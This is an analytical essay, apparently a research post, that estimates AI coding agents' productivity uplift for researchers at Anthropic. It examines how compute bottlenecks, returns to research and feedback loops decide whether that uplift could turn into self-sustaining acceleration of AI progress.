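According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than human code. This is some evidence that the code works, but not that it is valuable, because people have little reason to delete harmless code, such as a dashboard, even if it isn't very useful.

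### Coding because it is fun

Kwa infers what is valuable from how people spend their time. If researchers code a lot, he concludes that extra code must be worth having. But they may code more because it has become more enjoyable, or because their employer encourages them to use AI.

Suppose AI makes a researcher's coding five times as fast and σ is 1. Her best plan is to keep coding for 20 hours a week, which would give her five times as much code and an uplift of 2.24x. But she enjoys working with agents and codes for 32 hours, leaving eight for everything else. She now produces eight times as much code and 0.4 times as much of the other work, so her uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79x. Kwa's formulas would give about 2.9x, because her long coding hours would look like evidence that code easily replaces other work.

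Kwa accepts that this could happen. He thinks part of the misjudgement in METR's first trial came from inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff, but he can believe that they spend more time coding because it is fun. He expects the resulting error to grow with uplift. He still considers it secondary and prefers to start from total code output rather than coding uplift, because an estimate from coding uplift would have most of the same problems and depend more on σ.

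### Gains on low-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than changing the main training code, where a mistake could waste a lot of computing time. Kwa therefore also models low-stakes and high-stakes code separately. He assumes that the two are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5) and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding twice as fast.

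| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Kwa's researcher uplift | Uplift with consistent time shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x | 2.76x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x | 2.62x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x | 2.40x |

The last column corrects an inconsistency in Kwa's note. His formula for the value of code fits the time shares in the first column only when the share is 50%. With a share of 90%, for example, a researcher who followed his formula before AI would have spent only 75% of her coding time on low-stakes code. Measuring each kind of code relative to its amount before AI, as his main model does, removes the inconsistency. The range changes from 2.33x–2.66x to 2.40x–2.76x, so his conclusion still holds.

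Kwa combines this model with his central figure for longer code and gets 1.84x to 2.08x. These two plausible corrections alone bring the estimate down to about 2x, before any discount for barely useful code or time people spend coding for fun.

Uplift would be much lower still if AI sped up only low-stakes code. If that code took up a quarter of coding time before AI, uplift in this model could not exceed 1.33x, however much AI sped it up. Kwa rejects this case because Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand, so AI must be saving them at least some time on high-stakes code too. This is a good reason to expect some speedup on high-stakes code, but it doesn't establish how large that speedup is.

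The extra code could also come mainly from people who don't do research. Kwa acknowledges that research would then have sped up less than the total suggests. Anthropic sells software as well as building models, so a new product feature can raise the total without helping anyone run an experiment.

### Why Kwa and Greenblatt disagree

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic a researcher uplift of more than 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions or his conclusion. Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's first trial, agrees that 2x is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x than 8x. That gives an uplift of 1.6x under Cobb-Douglas.

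Rush's figure is almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x in his April post for Redwood Research. Greenblatt made his guess about three months before Kwa's note, but the date explains only a little of the difference between their estimates. Applying Kwa's method to the 5.8-fold increase in the first quarter would still give 2.4x.

That increase could be consistent with an uplift of 1.55x if the extra code was equivalent to only 2.4 times as much old code, or if coding took up a quarter of researchers' time before AI instead of half. Smaller errors in both assumptions would also be enough. Greenblatt's guess covers all the help that staff get from AI, so if AI also helped with other work, the gain from coding alone must have been less than 1.55x.

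Kwa's lower estimates seem more plausible than his central one, because the known errors in counting lines of code mostly make the count too high. But AI also helps with other work, which would raise the estimate, and nobody has measured that help well. A range of about 1.5x to 2.5x for the spring of 2026 is probably as precise as this evidence allows.

Anthropic has the data to narrow that range. Records of how its researchers spent their time in 2024 would show whether β is closer to a quarter or a half. Comparing them with current records would give an estimate of σ, which should be near 1 if the share of time spent coding has hardly changed. METR asked about time use in its 2026 survey, so it is practical to ask researchers such questions. But Anthropic would have to decide how to classify new kinds of work. The Korean summary reports that the share of work spent managing agents rose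 from 10% to 22%, and whether that counts as coding would noticeably affect the estimate of σ.

To measure unnecessary length, Anthropic could have a model remove every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then compare how much each sample shrinks. To measure usefulness, senior researchers could review a random sample of merged changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, and estimate how many hours of ordinary work they would have given up to get each one. If these checks reduced the eightfold increase to about 2.4x, they would support Greenblatt's estimate. A result above 6x would support Kwa's.

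Even with perfect measurements of code, people could still spend their time badly. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, and the Korean summary includes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. But the engineers chose when to adopt the tools, and more output doesn't mean better research. Anthropic could instead ask a randomly chosen group of researchers to spend a fixed part of each week away from their agents, planning experiments and reading results. If their research improved, the rest of the company is probably spending too much time on code.

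## From more productive researchers to faster AI progress

If AI made a company's researchers four times as productive, its AI progress would speed up by less than four times, because the extra productivity wouldn't give the company more chips for experiments or larger training runs.

### Greenblatt's formula

Greenblatt turned this into arithmetic in an appendix to his April 2026 post for Redwood Research. If a company's staff worked X times as fast and also had X times as much experiment compute, he reasons, research would go X times as fast. To estimate what happens when only the staff speed up, he uses a Cobb-Douglas function. Let U be researcher uplift and C the amount of experiment compute, as a multiple of what the company would otherwise have:

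algorithmic speedup = U^0.55 × C^0.45

He then assumes that better algorithms supply about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third. Only the first part speeds up:

overall speedup = 2/3 × algorithmic speedup + 1/3

With an uplift of 4x and no extra compute, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55), and AI as a whole improves about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall pace of progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3x. The formula describes the pace at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns to research.

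The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they change the answer a lot.

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic speedup at 4x uplift | Overall speedup at 4x uplift | Overall speedup at 1.55x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.1x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 1.2x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 1.2x | 3.7x |

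At Greenblatt's estimate of Anthropic's uplift, 1.55x, the exponent hardly matters because there is little speedup to convert. It matters most for estimating when the pace of progress will double. The share of progress that comes from algorithms matters less. If that share were half instead of two thirds, a 4x uplift would give an overall speedup of about 1.6x, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 7.4x.

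Researcher uplift of 1.5x to 2.5x seemed plausible at Anthropic in spring 2026. With an exponent of 0.55, that gives an overall speedup of 1.2x to 1.4x. Across all three exponents, the range is 1.1x to 1.6x.

These results assume that experiment compute stays the same, but AI agents run on chips that could have run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents took 20% of the chips that a company would otherwise use for experiments, C would be 0.8, and a 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by 1.6x instead of 1.75x.

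### How much uplift would double AI progress

Greenblatt estimates it would take about 5x. He understands the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, to imply about 8x. His formula simplifies that model and uses different constants. With a labour exponent of 0.44, it would also give about 8x.

Anthropic gives a far higher figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the 4x or so its staff reported, which would be about 40x. One reason it gives is that researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic based the estimate on its own figures for how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which it did not publish.

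In Greenblatt's formula, a 40x uplift would double the speed of AI progress only if the labour exponent were about 0.25, which is below the lowest value he considers plausible. With his preferred exponent, it would make progress more than five times as fast. He suspects that Anthropic uses an internal model that differs a lot from the public ones and makes the situation look less worrying. He wants the company to publish that model or let outsiders review it.

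Part of the disagreement may be about the poll rather than AI research. Suppose the staff's true uplift was 1.55x when they reported 4x, and they always overstate it by the same factor. A reported 40x would then mean a true uplift of about 15x, which corresponds to a labour exponent of about a third. Greenblatt accepts that Anthropic's claim would be reasonable if it only meant that progress might double once staff report 40x in a survey that mostly captures their impressions.

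Company budgets offer a rough check on the exponent. If a company divides its research budget well, the last dollar it spends on staff is worth as much as the last dollar it spends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that a 1% increase in staff then raises research effort by 1% times labour's share of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of a third, a 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by 1.4x, and doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of almost 16x.

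But a salary budget mainly adds staff because, as Greenblatt and Lifland point out, AI companies effectively can't pay for employees who are much faster or better than the ones they have. Since doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the headcount, the exponent for uplift should be somewhat higher than a third. That makes Anthropic's 40x look too high if it refers to true uplift, though it doesn't establish that Greenblatt's 5x is right.

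### Two opposite estimates from four companies

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. In their model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and staff good substitutes.

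They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must get larger as models do. In this version, research progress depends on how many experiments near the size of its main training runs a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept shifting their spending towards compute. This implies that they couldn't easily use people instead. The estimated σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

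The two results imply very different speedups. Suppose a 1% increase in labour currently raises algorithmic progress by 0.55%, as in Greenblatt's formula. A 4x uplift would then make algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast and double the overall rate of progress if σ is 2.58, but it would have no effect on either if σ is zero.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu call their measure of research compute the coarsest. They had one press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, so they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

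That assumption is especially harmful to the second estimate because it forces the number of near-frontier experiments to stay constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate effectively depends on how headcount changed. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate of σ would change, but a ratio that changed over time could affect them.

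The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. Companies may also have bought more compute because they learned that larger models work better, not because it was cheap. Whitfill and Wu also contributed to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the findings as inconclusive.

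### Why a compute bottleneck might bite late

Most of economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital in other industries are below 1. Critics of the idea that AI could rapidly speed up its own development have applied these estimates to AI research. With any σ below 1, a given amount of compute limits how fast progress can go.

Tom Davidson calculates these limits in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that labour and compute matter equally at the start. The table gives his limits for several values of σ. The last two columns show how much faster algorithms would improve at a particular uplift, calculated with the same formula.

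| σ | Maximum algorithmic speedup | Speedup at 4x uplift | Speedup at 100x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | 2.0x | 10x |
| 0.87 | About 100x | 1.9x | 6.8x |
| 0.83 | 32x | 1.9x | 6.0x |
| 0.71 | About 6x | 1.8x | 3.9x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.6x | 2.0x |

At an uplift of 4x, even a σ of 0.5 lowers the speedup only from 2x to 1.6x, so estimating the current pace of AI progress doesn't require knowing σ precisely unless it is close to zero. But at an uplift of 100x, σ is one of the most important unknowns.

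Davidson argues that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, so that compute would limit progress only after labour had grown enormously. One of his reasons is that most economic estimates cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital only about doubled, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation.

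Researchers can also get more out of the same chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Researchers with more time could design better experiments and end failing ones early. Some improvements, such as better software that lets a model use tools, may need little compute.

Davidson mainly argues that the lower values of σ imply implausibly low maximum speeds. If σ were 0.71, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make algorithms improve only six times as fast as today. He finds any limit below 10x implausible and has doubts about limits below 30x. He bases this judgement on thinking through what such researchers could do and on talking to people in the field, not on measurement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute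 will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

Greenblatt objects to a low σ on historical grounds. In their "slow corporations" post, Greenblatt and Lifland note that the compute available for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that popularised deep learning. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, making extra compute nearly useless.

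For example, suppose both inputs mattered equally in 2012, σ was 0.71, and compute then grew 10,000 times as much as labour. A 1% increase in compute would now speed up progress by only about 0.02%, so AI companies would have little reason to spend so much on compute.

This is a good argument against a low σ between labour and raw compute. It is much weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because frontier training runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Companies also had more than a decade to adapt to more compute, whereas AI could increase their research labour much faster.

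### Whether small experiments are enough

How severe the bottleneck is therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Davidson argues that they must predict it fairly well. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

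In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable advances need a lot of compute. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past improvements to language models into two groups. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the preprint behind his post, calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts with a baseline amount of compute but helps a lot with more, and compute-independent if it gives similar gains at both levels.

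The team measured the gain from each advance by how much extra compute a model would need to reach the same accuracy without it. They tested several advances on a model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2. Three compute-independent advances together gave about 3.5x. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives 10x to 50x at large scale, according to the literature they reviewed. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

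He thinks Davidson underestimates how much compute a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses. A test on a few hundred H100 chips is tiny next to a full training run, but it uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Such mid-sized experiments may have been enough to reveal advances that depend on compute, which would explain why progress continued despite fewer frontier-scale runs.

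This evidence has a large gap because the team ran its experiments only at small scale, so its claim that some advances work much better at large scale relies on other people's results. The team also measured only how well models predicted text, and left out training methods applied after pretraining. And researchers may not need large experiments to discover an advance that helps only large models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips to train a Llama model. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important techniques were compute-dependent, but DeepSeek developed them with limited hardware.

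*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the view that scale matters. Extrapolating from experiments, it attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the progress may therefore have come from using a few ideas in ever larger training runs rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

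If so, Greenblatt's formula has a problem that changing the exponents won't fix. It adds the contributions of algorithms and training compute as if each could grow without the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and doubling A doesn't raise capability until T also rises. Under this model, a company with much faster researchers could accumulate good algorithms it didn't yet have the compute to use. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works like this, but they consider it well established that algorithmic progress has favoured large models. That is a reason to prefer the lower results from Greenblatt's formula, at least for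 pretraining.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining three companies that use the same total amount of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Typical of a leading AI company | All world-class |

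NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp has AI researchers that match the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast. SlowCorp has a small, mediocre staff with only a week to use a year's worth of NormalCorp's compute.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, he argues, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20x speedup. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than NormalCorp has to explain why additional research labour stops being useful at about the level companies happen to have now.

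To make that point, the post describes imaginary aliens who have as much compute as people do but think 50 times more slowly. A sceptic among them could doubt, for the same reasons, that faster researchers would help them. Yet human companies show that faster researchers would help them a great deal.

Greenblatt's formula gives numbers similar to his guesses. With an adjustment for the difficulty of dividing work among more people, but not for the quality of staff, SlowCorp's algorithmic research comes out about 16 times slower than NormalCorp's and AutomatedCorp's about 16 times faster. The agreement shows that his views are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence, since both the guesses and the exponents are his.

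The post considers several reasons why the two jumps might not be symmetrical. A week may be too short for people to start a project, which would make SlowCorp look worse than it would in a fair comparison. Companies may also have balanced their spending so that neither labour nor compute is especially scarce. Similarly, a farm with the right amount of water for its land would lose most of its wheat if it lost most of its water, but would gain little from extra water. Greenblatt doubts that this balance matters much, because the industry has already changed its supply of compute so drastically.

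The thought experiment is good at exposing inconsistent intuitions, but it can't measure anything, because nobody has seen a company like SlowCorp. A company that had always had vast compute and few researchers would have developed very different methods, such as automated search for better designs. A company that was suddenly put in SlowCorp's position would probably do much worse. It is hard to know which of these two companies Greenblatt's tenfold guess describes.

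### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, each with the employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and there would be enough extra compute to run the copies.

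| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take with the AI copies | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2x to 2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10x; 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x; 5x to 10x |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said his field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. But none of them expected the extra labour to be useless, as it would be if σ were zero.

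They disagreed most about small experiments. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would speed it up 10x. One interviewee warned that some techniques show no benefit in small models. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3.

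The interview answers vary too much to show which exponent in Greenblatt's formula is right. Suppose having 30 times as many researchers is equivalent to a speed increase of only 30^0.3, or about 2.8x, because they duplicate each other's work. The scenario then amounts to an uplift of about 83x. The formula gives an overall speedup of 2.8x with a labour exponent of 0.3, 7.9x with 0.55 and 15x with 0.7, and all three speedups are within the range of the interview answers.

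The interviewers found these five researchers through their own contacts and think they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The five were also imagining something far beyond current tools, and they could be right about the effect of 900 times the labour but wrong about the effect of a 2x uplift.

### Limits on parallel work

Greenblatt's formula takes researcher uplift as its input, so someone first has to convert the work of many AI agents into an equivalent increase in researchers' speed. If AI were instead equivalent to having four times as many staff, researcher uplift would be only 2.6x, assuming the exponent of 0.7 that he and Lifland used for moderate growth in headcount is right. Overall progress would speed up by about 1.5x rather than 1.75x.

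In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that such fixed powers are too optimistic for very large increases. A fixed power implies that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already a billion. He thinks a research effort can use only a limited amount of labour at any given time, and that raising that limit takes better tools for dividing and combining work.

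One cause of the limit is that researchers have to run some experiments one after another. Suppose a team needs three days to prepare an experiment and seven days to run it, and has to see the result before planning the next one. If AI makes the preparation four times as fast, each round takes 7.75 days instead of ten, a speedup of 1.29x. More chips would let the team pursue other ideas at the same time, but they wouldn't necessarily shorten the seven-day run. Greenblatt leaves this out of his formula because he doesn't think it makes a huge difference.

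The other cause is coordination. Agents have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They have some advantages over people, because a new copy can start with everything another copy knows. But copies of one model share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

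He doesn't know at what point extra agents stop helping, and nobody has measured it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. Researchers could then find that limit and see how much it rises with better coordination tools.

### Measuring the trade-off

Newer models have not resolved the question of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, accounts for duplicated effort but explicitly leaves out shortages of experiment compute. Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies randomise teams' resources, using AI agents in place of some human labour to save money.

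Their easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers without adding compute would add almost no progress, σ would probably be close to zero, and even a large uplift would barely speed up AI progress.

However, a question about doubling labour would not distinguish well between the other possibilities. If labour and compute matter equally now, doubling labour speeds up research by 1.41x when σ is 1 and by 1.33x when it is 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. With ten times the labour, the speedups would be 3.2x and 1.8x. Managers should therefore also answer the question for a tenfold increase, even though they would have less experience to base their answer on.

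## Whether a research speedup would sustain itself

AI could speed up research once and then speed it up no further. Suppose a new model raises researcher uplift from 1x to 2x, and later models help no more than it does. With Greenblatt's formula and his preferred exponent, overall AI progress would become about 1.3 times as fast. It would then get no faster, and might slow down again as improvements become harder to find.

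In a self-sustaining loop, faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts this as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue across a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

Whether a speedup sustains itself also depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it. Suppose a company makes its algorithms 10% more efficient, the resulting model helps researchers find another 5%, and that leads to another 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, they shrink toward zero and add up to about 20%, twice the original gain. If each gain were as large as the last, progress would continue at a steady pace with no extra staff or chips. If each were larger, progress would accelerate.

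### Returns to research

Whether the gains shrink depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work reporting that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

Economists measure this with the returns to research, r. Suppose a company doubles its research input and keeps it at the new level. Progress speeds up, then slows as the easier improvements run out. By the time progress returns to its old pace, software is 2^r times as efficient as when the input doubled. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, meaning the company needs half as much training compute to reach a given capability. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples.

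If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. When r is above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency, which then more than doubles the number of researchers again, so each round of gains can be larger than the last. When r is below 1, each round is smaller and the gains fade.

Ho and Whitfill, in the Epoch AI piece that proposed randomising compute budgets, use this model:

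growth rate of A = k × F^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, F is research input and k is a constant. λ measures how strongly extra input speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is λ/β. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growth in research input must have just offset the growing difficulty. Then r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of F, so Ho and Whitfill can estimate it without knowing λ or β.

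### What happens when compute is fixed

For language models, they used data on OpenAI from the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and existing estimates of how fast software efficiency improves. The growth rates are natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means tripling every year.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 1.3 | 3.7x |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3x |
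| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0x |

They estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute makes up about two thirds of research input. Their numbers then give:

growth in research input = 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The estimate of 0.96 is just below the threshold of 1, and given the quality of the data, the true value could easily be above it. But over those years OpenAI was adding both staff and chips. If AI supplies more research labour while compute stays fixed, only a third of the input grows. Doubling the labour then multiplies research input by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and the effective returns fall to 0.96/3, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers. Their central figures for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning were above 1, but dividing by three puts them all below 1.

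The estimate of r depends on how fast software efficiency grows, which is uncertain. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when training after the first phase is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Tenfold growth would raise r to 2.0, or to 0.67 with fixed compute. Efficiency would have had to grow about 32-fold a year for the loop to sustain itself on fixed compute, which is within his interval.

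OpenAI also used ideas from academic research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including academic research would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

Dividing by three may also be too large a correction, because more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. If the number of experiments doubled along with the number of AI researchers, r would stay at 0.96, though this wouldn't help with near-frontier experiments. The loop would fade sooner if labour and compute are poorer substitutes than Ho and Whitfill assume, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

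### Three links in the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, starts from the same idea but doesn't assume that AI already does all the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute. They find its strength by multiplying three effects:

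loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Above a strength of 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

They set returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same.

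The researchers have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, which is the hardest effect to measure. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be for the speedup to sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

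Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the February 2025 model that many developers used in METR's first trial. If uplift rose over those 16 points from 1x to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, it grew about 9% per point. That gives a loop strength of roughly 0.56. The loop would therefore fade, but it would still more than double the eventual gain from any outside boost to research.

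The 9% is probably too high. The 4x uplift was for Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and staff probably overestimated it. It also covers only people's productivity, which is one input to research effort. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, a 4x uplift raises research effort by only about 5% per point. An uplift of 1.5x to 2.5x, which seemed plausible for spring 2026, raises it by 1% to 3% per point.

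However, the 15% threshold is also uncertain. If research effort still tripled each year but efficiency grew faster or slower than threefold, the threshold would change:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2x | 24% |
| 3x | 15% |
| 10x | 7% |
| 50x | 4% |

At Ho's best guess of tenfold growth, 9% per point would be enough, but 5% would not. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, because companies are giving far more compute to coding agents. Unless efficiency also grows faster, this would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

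An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 1x to 1.5x over the first 12 points and then to 4x over the last four, it would have grown by 3% per point at first and 28% per point more recently. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What would make an acceleration fade

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think it is likely because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others.

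Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, so the same money goes 1.8 times as far. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total only to $50.5 million, a further gain of 1.09x. After that, almost no gains remain unless AI starts to help with the other process.

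Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips uses half of their capacity, research can at most double the code's efficiency. AI may be most useful for this kind of work, because checking the result automatically takes little compute.

Shortages of human judgement, experiment compute or training compute could also weaken the loop. Data could be a limit too, because much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Some data improvements, such as filtering out bad text, are one-time gains, but AI might be able to produce others, such as new environments in which models practise tasks.

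Giving agents more computing time to search for improvements seems so far to be a weak way to sustain a research speedup, because they soon ran out of improvements in METR's NanoGPT test.

Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, and distinguishes three cases. If the tools for dividing and combining work improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit doesn't matter. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Switching from people to AI researchers might also bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, which would look like the start of a self-sustaining speedup even if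 the limit then held progress back.

METR researchers write in a July note about the economics paper that they don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view is compatible with the paper's calculation that the loop is currently too weak, because that calculation is very rough and covers only the recent past.

### Feedback through chips and money

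More capable AI could also help design better chips and earn money to pay for more chips and research. Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain themselves together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. If both improve by 1%, each then improves by another 1.1%, so the gains grow.

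*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth in such a network. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between fields of research and the feedback from higher output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields.

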